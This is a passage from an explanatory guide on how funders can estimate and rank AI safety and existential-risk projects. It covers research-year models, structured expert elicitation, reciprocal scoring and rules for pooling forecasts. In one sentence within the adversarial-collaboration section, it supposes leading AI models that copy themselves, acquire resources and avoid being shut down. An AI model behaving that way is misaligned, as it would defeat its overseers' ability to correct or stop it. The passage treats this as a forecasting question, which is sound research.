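The ranking by score per dollar has reversed even though the projects haven't changed, so a funder should never divide this kind of score by a cost.

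Adding scores also lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness. On the 0-to-4 scale, a project that addresses a huge and neglected risk but has no chance of working can score 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. A project that scores 2 on all three criteria gets only 6, even though it could do some good. Multiplying the scores would fix this, but only if each score stands for a real quantity, and then the rater has to estimate probabilities again.

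A rubric stops raters from forgetting a criterion and spares them from inventing tiny numbers, but it can hide the assumptions that matter most. Researchers at Rethink Priorities assumed that AI accounts for a large majority of existential risk, and acknowledged that this skewed the list heavily towards AI. They also judged ideas in the abstract, though they warned that most of a project's value depends on who runs it.

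### Years of research

Another approach is to count something that projects produce and that probably affects survival. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models that count quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by better researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more, and later work counts for less.

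*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the first four programs in this table. The last two took place at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
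| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. Most of that difference comes from cost. The fellowship cost about 1,700 times as much, while the social event's estimated benefit is only 3.5 times as large. The costs are the most reliable numbers in the table, but the benefits depend on guesses about what people would otherwise have worked on.

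The social event cost about $15 per person, which implies roughly 350 guests, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. To reach the total of 150 quality-adjusted research years, each guest would have to add about 0.4. The model assumes that guests shifted very slightly towards more relevant topics for years afterwards, and it counts each professor as ten scientists. If the event did not change the guests' research at all, its true score is zero. Under the model's assumptions, the event did more good than paying a scientist with ten times the average ability to spend a year on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

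The fellowship's figure changed more. With only costs and participant numbers, the model gave 15 research years per million dollars. Including the jobs participants might get raised this to 39, and including their ability and choice of topic raised it to 340. Adjusting for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving the field and delay then cut it to 4.7. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of work eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year today. This discount lowers the figure most for a program for teenagers.

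The discount rate can also change the order. The student group ranks first among the student programs at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. Switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a program's result by a factor of a thousand. The modellers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the fellowship's inputs with the main organizers.

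The social event's score also doesn't show where a funder should put the next $9 million, because that sum would pay for about 1,700 such events and NeurIPS takes place only once a year.

### Comparing different kinds of output

Writing the survival gain as a product shows when an intermediate unit helps:

survival gain per dollar = units per dollar × survival gain per unit.

If two programs both produce research years and the quality adjustments are right, a funder can rank them without knowing how much a year of research lowers existential risk, because that factor is the same for both and cancels. It doesn't cancel when one program produces research and the other produces something else. Politicians and lobbyists produce no research years, so a treaty campaign would score zero on the center's scale.

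In Manifund's analysis *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch compare channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They multiply the minutes people spend watching by three weights, for how important the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. Good channels produce about 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar.

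Some inputs are easy to correct. One creator replied that the analysis had understated the time people spent watching his videos about tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. The quality weights can't be corrected by checking records. The same creator objected that the analysis gave his YouTube videos a sixtieth of the weight it gave those of Robert Miles, a better-known maker of AI safety videos, although one of his own most watched videos was an interview with Miles. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if what matters is whether viewers take action.

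A funder might have to choose between the undergraduate stipends, which produce 340 research years per million dollars, and a channel that produces 200 viewer-minutes per dollar. About $2,900 buys either one research year or about 590,000 viewer-minutes, and the funder must decide which does more for survival. The units were meant to avoid that judgment, and neither analysis addresses it.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked for exchange rates of this kind in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024). He used 50 responses from readers with experience in AI alignment, who valued various outcomes in units of one additional technical researcher. Their median price for a researcher was $125,000. They valued an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy as much as giving a good grantmaker about $8.1 million, or adding 65 researchers or 32.5 makers of explanatory videos.

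One commenter found the value for policy extremely implausible, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another said he would probably choose the videos. The survey had defined the five points, but a comment in the same discussion called the definition poor, so the two commenters may have been valuing different things. Better measurement of the outputs would not settle such a dispute. In the Active Site trial, researchers measured novices' laboratory success directly, and forecasters still had to guess how much that success affected the risk of an outbreak.

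## Structured elicitation when the outcome cannot be checked

A funder can count research years, viewer-minutes or signed treaties, but somebody still has to guess how much the result changes the odds of survival. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting such guesses. It sets who answers, in what order, what they see of each other's answers, and sometimes what earns them money. These procedures make estimates somewhat more accurate on questions with known answers, but they have done little to narrow disagreements about the risk from AI.

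### Two private estimates and a discussion

The IDEA protocol, described by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Its early users were mostly ecologists, who, as Hemming and Burgman, in *Who to Trust?*, point out, often have to make decisions without good data. A panel rating a treaty campaign would use it like this:

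1. Each member reads the proposal and privately writes down an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The panel discusses why they differ, what the question means and what evidence some members missed. Nobody has to agree.
3. Each member privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates by a rule chosen in advance, such as a plain average.

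Keeping the first round private stops whoever speaks first from anchoring the others, and keeping the second round private as well lets a junior member continue to disagree with a senior one.

For each quantity, members give their lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best estimate, in that order, so that they consider evidence in both directions before settling on one number. They then say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. Because people choose different levels of confidence, the facilitator rescales the ranges to a common level. Suppose a rater thinks the campaign adds between 0.05 and 2 basis points, with a best estimate of 0.5 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives −0.1 to 2.5 basis points.

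That range includes harm, which the rater never suggested. If the facilitator widens the range on a logarithmic scale instead, it runs from about 0.02 to 3.2, which is closer to what the rater probably meant. A logarithmic scale cannot represent harm, though, so the panel needs a separate question about the chance that the campaign backfires.

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. They fill in questionnaires, a facilitator circulates a summary of the anonymous answers, and this repeats until the answers settle, often with consensus as the goal. IDEA has only two rounds of estimates, lets people talk to each other directly, and doesn't aim for consensus. Not aiming for consensus suits a funder better, because a procedure that ends when everybody agrees can hide a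 tenfold disagreement about a project that the funder should know about.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol remotely on questions about natural resources. Pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. Discussion and revision removed ambiguities in the wording and improved the estimates further.

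Some of this should carry over to survival gains. Averaging cancels independent errors on any subject, and answers can't sensibly be combined if people read the question differently. It is less clear that discussion would make the estimates more accurate. Discussion helps when one person knows a fact that another lacks, and there are few such facts about how a fellowship affects the odds of extinction. In Nuño Sempere's experiment with AI safety grants, which had nearly the same steps, the raters' ranges overlapped more after an hour of discussion, but nobody could tell whether the ranges had become more accurate.

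### Paying people to predict another team

Careful estimating takes work, and a fixed fee pays just as much for a careless answer. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy instead, but that requires a known outcome and somebody left to pay the reward. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that promises to reward an adviser next quarter for correctly predicting whether it goes bankrupt. The adviser does best by reporting no chance of bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm won't pay.

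*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organizers can score and pay everyone within days, even for a question about the year 2100.

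The scheme is meant to make honesty the best strategy. A forecaster who thinks the other team is careful and has much the same evidence should expect its median to be near the truth. The best way to predict that median is then to work out the right answer. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. The forecaster's best report is

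(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) ÷ (α + π).

If the others are honest and unbiased, their expected answer equals the forecaster's own estimate, so the forecaster reports that estimate whatever the weights are.

The formula also implies that forecasters who expect the other team to be biased will do best by shifting their own reports toward that bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fellowship averts 2 microdooms but expects the other team, made up of enthusiasts, to say 10. If the forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, the best report is 6. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, the best report is 8. A larger prize encourages more effort, but it also moves the report further from what the forecaster believes.

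Forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to say zero, none of them gains by saying anything else. But 500 million is the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone who does it arrives at the same number. It is doubtful that forecasters would converge like this on existential risk. After four months of work in the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

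The scheme discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx". Similarly, a virologist who knows why a vaccine platform will fail may rate it too highly because they expect the other team not to know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the team misses it is 0.5%. But with a dozen people, as in their tournament on Covid-19 policies, the chance is 28%, and whoever finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

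Participants could also cheat, for example if two friends on opposite teams agreed on their numbers. The suggested defences are to keep team membership secret, watch how people reason, and use more than two teams. In an earlier experiment with a related scheme, which Lehmann reviews, online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people on a fixed fee were more truthful. But the game made cheating unusually easy because the workers played many rounds. Telling the truth also took no effort, so paying for effort could not have helped.

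None of these defences helps if both teams make the same mistake. If everyone has read the same overoptimistic report about a project, they will predict each other well and collect their prizes.

### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of winning $100. They also had 17 superforecasters answer the same questions. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average of the group whose prizes were random. Lower numbers are better.

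| Group | Error of the best guess | Error across the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for predicting the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for predicting the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) did about as well as people paid to predict the outcome when judged on their best guesses, and slightly but significantly worse when judged on the ranges they gave. Both groups did better than people whose prizes were random. The superforecasters' advantage over the random-prize group was about three times the gain from reciprocal scoring, which suggests that choosing the right people matters more than the payment rule, though the superforecasters also received higher fees and spent about three times as long on the survey.

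Lehmann objects that this was not really a test of reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who were trying to predict the real outcome. The participants also had good reason to think the panel was more accurate than they were. When two teams only predict each other, their forecasts aren't tied to the real outcome in this way, and skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

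A second study, in August 2020, came closer to ranking a funder's list. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They worked for two weeks, working alone for the first four days. They had to imagine that each policy took effect immediately, so that their estimates would reflect the policy and not the bad news that might lead a government to adopt it.

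The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the forecast that a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people would do little. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though the order they assessed was stricter than most real ones.

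Agreement of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because the organizers were paying people to agree, both teams could read the same epidemiological models, and there was no third team working without that incentive for comparison. The forecasters also expected 280,000 deaths in 2020, when there were nearly 379,000, though that alone doesn't make their ranking wrong. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

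Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that he could not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that respondents don't understand how their answers affect their pay. The review does include an encouraging result for low-probability events: paying people for closeness to a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as a Brier score did. A common approach is to tell people that honesty will maximize their reward, without explaining how. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake, and 47% when they were also told this. People whose money was really at stake gave 44%. But the claim holds only if everyone else is honest too, so it may be false, and panelists who find that out may stop trusting the funder.

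### Applying it to risk reduction

In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues suggest having teams predict each other's estimates of each policy's survival gain, and ranking the policies by gain per dollar. But they point out that the best policy per dollar isn't always the best choice. Suppose one policy costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 100 basis points, while another costs $100 million and cuts it by 200. The first ranks higher because it costs $10,000 per basis point and the second costs $500,000. But a funder with $100 million can't buy both, and should choose the second unless the $99 million left after buying the first could buy at least 100 basis points elsewhere.

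Another suggestion is to check whether teams favor whatever already exists. If a team would keep a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring program but would not start it from scratch, its ranking reflects a preference for the status quo as well as a judgment about risk.

Karger and colleagues concede that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They say this problem is worse for policies than for explanations of events, because a team can test an explanation by seeing whether it improves forecasts. They estimate that their full program would cut a 10% extinction risk to 5.7%, and that a policymaker asking a trusted expert to pick a policy would cut it to 8%, but they call these effect sizes guesswork.

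### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

If nobody can check a long-run estimate, forecasters can still look for near-term events that would change it. A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events, each with a probability and an updated estimate of the outcome. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, and would change that estimate a lot. They repeated this for later dates and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

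To compare questions, they measured how far each answer would move a forecaster's estimate and weighted the moves by the probability of each answer. For an outcome U and an event C,

value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far the new probability p is from the old one, q. Dividing by the value of a question that would settle the matter completely gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

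For example, someone puts a risk at 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. Learning whether the event happens would remove, on average, about 14% of the uncertainty about the risk. If an event would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, learning whether it happens would remove only about 0.5% on average, because it will almost certainly not happen.

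Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of the risk, rated a shortlist of the questions alongside popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best new question, about AI causing many deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. The best question from the websites, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, would remove 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

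This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The same eight people had helped choose the shortlist, while the researchers chose the website questions mainly for popularity. One strong opinion could also dominate an average, and for every question at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing. The measure records how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions resolve in 2030.

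An answer can also improve a funder's estimate of a risk without helping it choose among projects that address that risk. If an answer doubles the estimated baseline risk from AI, the funder could move money from vaccines to AI, but the estimated gains of all AI projects would rise in the same proportion, so their ranking would not change. A funder choosing among AI projects should ask questions whose answers could change its estimate of one project relative to another, such as whether AI companies adopt a grantee's earlier research.

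### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one with 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. A project that removes a tenth of that risk would raise the chance of survival by 250 basis points using the concerned group's estimate and by 1 using the skeptics'.

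The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between their estimates.

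One reason is that if both groups give an event the same probability and update consistently, learning whether it happened leaves the gap between them unchanged on average. A question can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree about what will happen soon, and in the 2022 tournament the most and least worried participants made nearly the same short-run forecasts.

Some unlikely answers would still change the forecasts. The skeptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, the skeptics' estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group would also become more worried.

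The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that one of a set of bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. The set included extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. A funder could use this to choose projects with lasting benefits, such as institutions that can respond to AI whenever it becomes dangerous, though the collaboration did not collect estimates of how well any project would work.

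The organizers recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. Failure to converge is also common in this kind of work. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations and found that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey left out collaborations that collapsed, which probably did worse.

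### Models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods in detailed models of harm from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the nonprofit SaferAI, break a risk into scenarios and each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. For a cyberattack, the calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

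Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers whose AI system reaches a given score on a benchmark. In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to six per group and the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $90 million. A safeguard that brings the chance back to 2% would reduce it by $30 million a year, and a funder could compare that safeguard with a measure that reduces the number of attempts.

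The experts follow the IDEA protocol, giving a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to get a distribution of total damage. Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models to make the estimates, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk.

Breaking the problem down this way lets readers see which input causes a disagreement, and records exist for some inputs, such as the number of attacks. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm clearly caused by AI to test the models against. They have mainly worked on cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars. A model of extinction would need a final step from damage to extinction, and no records exist for that step.

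In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's open questions, including which scenarios a model should cover, how to combine expert judgment with test results, how to tell whether a model is any good, and who should build and update it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but nobody agrees on what that is. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

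One alternative to a chain of scenarios is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can represent how the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones. But experts then have to supply many more probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones. An event with five yes-or-no causes can require 32 estimates, one for each combination of causes, and a funder comparing small grants is unlikely to find anyone who will think carefully about them all.

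### A procedure for ten proposals

A funder with ten proposals and six raters could use a simpler version of these methods. Having two panels predict each other's ratings would probably not be worth the trouble at this scale, so the funder would pay the raters a fixed fee.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Describe every project on one page, with its full cost, what happens without it, and the same time span and definition of survival. | Arithmetic. Deciding what happens without the project is judgment. |
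| Choose raters who know the subjects and disagree with each other, and exclude anyone with a stake in a proposal. | Pooling diverse estimates works on checkable questions. The number six is judgment. |
| Give all raters the same baseline risks. Have each privately estimate the project's chance of delivery, the share of the risk it would then remove, and the chance and size of any harm, with a lowest, highest and best value for each. | Experiments show that question format can change answers enormously. The estimates themselves are judgment. |
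| Share the estimates without names, discuss the widest disagreements, and have everyone revise privately. | Tests of IDEA on checkable questions. |
| Multiply each rater's own answers, subtract expected harm, and only then pool the raters' results. | Arithmetic. The choice of pooling rule has evidence from other kinds of forecast. |
| Shrink the pooled gains towards the average, more strongly for little-studied projects, and divide the costs by them. | Statistical theory. How much to shrink is judgment. |
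| For the top few, write down what the funder should see within a year if the project is working, and what would move it down the list. | Milestones are checkable. Their link to survival is judgment. |

If six raters each take 20 minutes per project for the first estimate and five for the revision, with a two-hour meeting in between, they spend about 37 hours in total. A funder with less time could have all six rate every project privately and discuss only the three or four whose rank depends on which rater the funder believes.

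## Combining several people's estimates

Once several raters have privately estimated how much each proposal raises the odds of survival, the funder has to turn their numbers into one. There are several rules for doing this, and the choice of rule can decide which project comes first. Suppose projects A and B cost the same, and five raters estimate their survival gains in basis points:

| | Five raters' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
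|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.1, 1, 1, 10, 100 | 22.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Project B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A wins by the mean but loses by the other two rules. Its high mean comes almost entirely from the one rater who said 100. Without that rater, A's mean falls to 3 and B wins by every rule.

### The case for each average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, and the median is the middle estimate. To get the geometric mean of n estimates, the funder multiplies them together and takes the nth root, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. With probabilities, forecasters usually apply this to the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

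pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n),

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds).

If one rater puts a risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.6%. If the second rater lowers their figure to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.5%. Most survival gains are so small that their probabilities and odds are almost equal, so a funder can take the geometric mean of the gains directly.

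The mean is the right rule if one of the raters is correct and the funder has no idea which. Each rater then has a one-in-five chance of being right about project A, and its expected gain is 22.4 basis points. But more often every rater is somewhat wrong, and the estimate of 100 may be the furthest off. If errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, as in the earlier example of twenty projects and one noisy rater, the mean of a very large panel approaches about 14 times the true value. For a well-studied project, with errors of a quarter of a power of ten, it approaches about 1.2 times the true value. Ranking by means would therefore favor little-studied projects by a factor of about twelve, because people disagree about them more.

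The geometric mean settles on the true value in both cases, as long as raters are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also prevents a rater who inflates every gain equally from changing the order. If one of five raters multiplies every gain by ten, every project's geometric mean rises by the same factor of 1.6. But a rater who exaggerates the differences between projects still gets more influence. In Nuño Sempere's experiment with research papers, Gavin Leech's values covered 12.6 powers of ten and Fin Moorhouse's covered 5.1, so Leech would have about two and a half times as much influence on a pooled ranking.

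A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other raters think. In the 2022 tournament, five superforecasters put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. The funder could replace each zero with a very small number, but the result would then depend on which number they chose. Project A's geometric mean would be 0.63 if its lowest estimate were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, and 0.25 if that estimate were 0.000001. A rater who expects a project to do harm gives a negative gain, which has no logarithm, so the geometric mean can't include it.

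The median works with zeros and negative numbers, and one rater's misplaced decimal point or bias toward a friend's charity can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. If three raters expect a project to add 1 basis point and two expect it to take away 20, the median is a gain of 1 and the mean is a loss of 7.4. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, gives a loss of 6. For project A it gives 4, so B still ranks higher. The trimmed mean is a reasonable choice when any rater expects harm.

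The rule also affects the baseline risks that go into an estimate. The table shows the yearly risks implied by the tournament participants' forecasts of extinction by 2100, leaving out the zeros.

| Pooling rule | Extinction from AI | Extinction from natural causes other than disease | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.0084% | 14 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.000047% | 117 |
| Median | 0.013% | 0.000064% | 201 |

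If an AI project and an asteroid project each removed a tenth of their risk, their survival gains would differ 14-fold or 201-fold, depending on how the same answers are averaged. A funder can easily calculate all three averages. If the higher-ranked project changes with the averaging method, as it does for A and B, the next step is to ask the rater who said 100 what they know that the others don't.

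### Pushing the pooled figure outwards

On questions with known answers, pooled probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Extremizing corrects this by pushing them towards 0% or 100%:

new probability = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the pooled probability and a is a number above 1. This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. With a = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why it helps to move a combined forecast further from 50%. If the right forecast is 99%, people can overshoot by only one point but undershoot by many, so the mean ends up too low. Careful forecasters also stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Using the median avoids the first problem but not the second. If ten people each say 60% for a different reason, anyone who knew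 all ten reasons could be much more confident.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested the rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate, and even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. On about 900 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds again beat the median and the mean, but only slightly, with Brier scores of 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122 respectively (lower is better). Those scores are for combined forecasts that gave recent forecasts more weight. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, so giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice among these three rules.

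*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules for combining forecasts on up to three sets of forecasts, two about world events and one about whether published findings would replicate. An extremized mean did best overall, and the plain mean and the median were often among the worst. The differences were small, with Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15 on the replication questions. Hanea and colleagues point out that extremizing worked because the average forecast was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. Extremizing moves the average further from 50%, so it makes a forecast on the wrong side worse.

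These results support pooling in general more than any one rule, and extremizing should not be used on survival estimates. With a = 2.5, extremizing turns a 1% risk of extinction into about 1 in 98,000, a thousandfold cut without any new evidence. The formula assumes that someone who knows nothing would start at 50%, which makes no sense for extinction. A variant that pushes forecasts away from the historical rate of similar events did better on the Metaculus questions, but existential catastrophes have no historical rate.

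The right amount of extremizing also depends on how much information forecasters share, as modeled in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Teams of superforecasters often need little or none because their forecasts have already converged, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). A panel that has discussed every proposal is in a similar position. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. The correction for the optimizer's curse also makes estimates less extreme.

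### Errors that raters share

Pooling estimates improves a ranking because independent errors partly cancel. In the twenty-project example, with one rater, the top-ranked project's likely true gain is 2.6 times the typical project's. With five equally noisy raters whose errors are independent, it rises to about 5 times, if the funder takes the geometric mean of their estimates for each project.

Raters who make the same mistakes gain much less. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth

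n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five raters are worth 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

| Panel | Independent raters it is worth | Top project's estimated gain (typical project = 1) | Likely true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 122 | 2.6 |
| Five raters, correlation 0.8 | 1.2 | 89 | 2.8 |
| Five raters, correlation 0.5 | 1.7 | 53 | 3.2 |
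| Unlimited raters, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Five raters, independent errors | 5 | 18 | 5.0 |

Shared errors change the ranking only when they affect some projects more than others, since overrating every project equally leaves the order the same. If all five raters have read the same flattering report about one fellowship, the fellowship moves up the list, and averaging their estimates won't correct the error. People who work on existential risk read the same few published estimates, go to the same conferences and often trained under each other, so shared errors are likely. Their agreement can also be mistaken for precision. Kantor recalls an old joke about asking 1,000 people to guess the size of the emperor's nose, where the average has a tiny standard error even if nobody has ever seen the emperor.

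Covid-19 forecasts give an idea of how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of combining estimates. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the models that research groups submitted to a US government collection of these forecasts. Combining the models should have improved accuracy by 97% if they had been unbiased and their errors independent, but it improved accuracy by only 34%. Some of the shortfall probably came from bias, but the errors were also highly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.86 in one cluster of 14 models.

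A funder can gain more from adding one outsider than from adding several more colleagues. Suppose four raters have errors that correlate at 0.5, and the funder can add either another colleague or an outsider whose errors are independent but 50% larger than a colleague's. With the outsider, the top-ranked project is probably 3.5 times as good as the typical one, compared with 3.2 times with the colleague. The outsider would still be the better choice if their errors were twice as large as a colleague's. Nobody can measure these correlations for survival gains, since that would require knowing the true gains, but a funder can ask raters where they got their numbers.

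### Weights earned on test questions

Instead of counting everyone equally, a funder could give more weight to raters who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the 1980s and which analysts have since used for nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning, does this with test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

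1. The analyst writes about ten test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, and the experts don't.
2. For these and for the real questions, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert on how well the true values fit the stated ranges. An expert with sound ranges would miss three or more times out of ten about 7% of the time, and five or more times only 0.2% of the time, so five misses earn a very low score.
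4. The analyst multiplies this by a score for narrow ranges, gives zero weight to experts below a cutoff for accuracy, and averages the others' probability distributions using the combined scores as weights.

Narrow ranges can't make up for an expert's inaccuracy, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands or more, while narrowness scores typically differ by a factor of about three.

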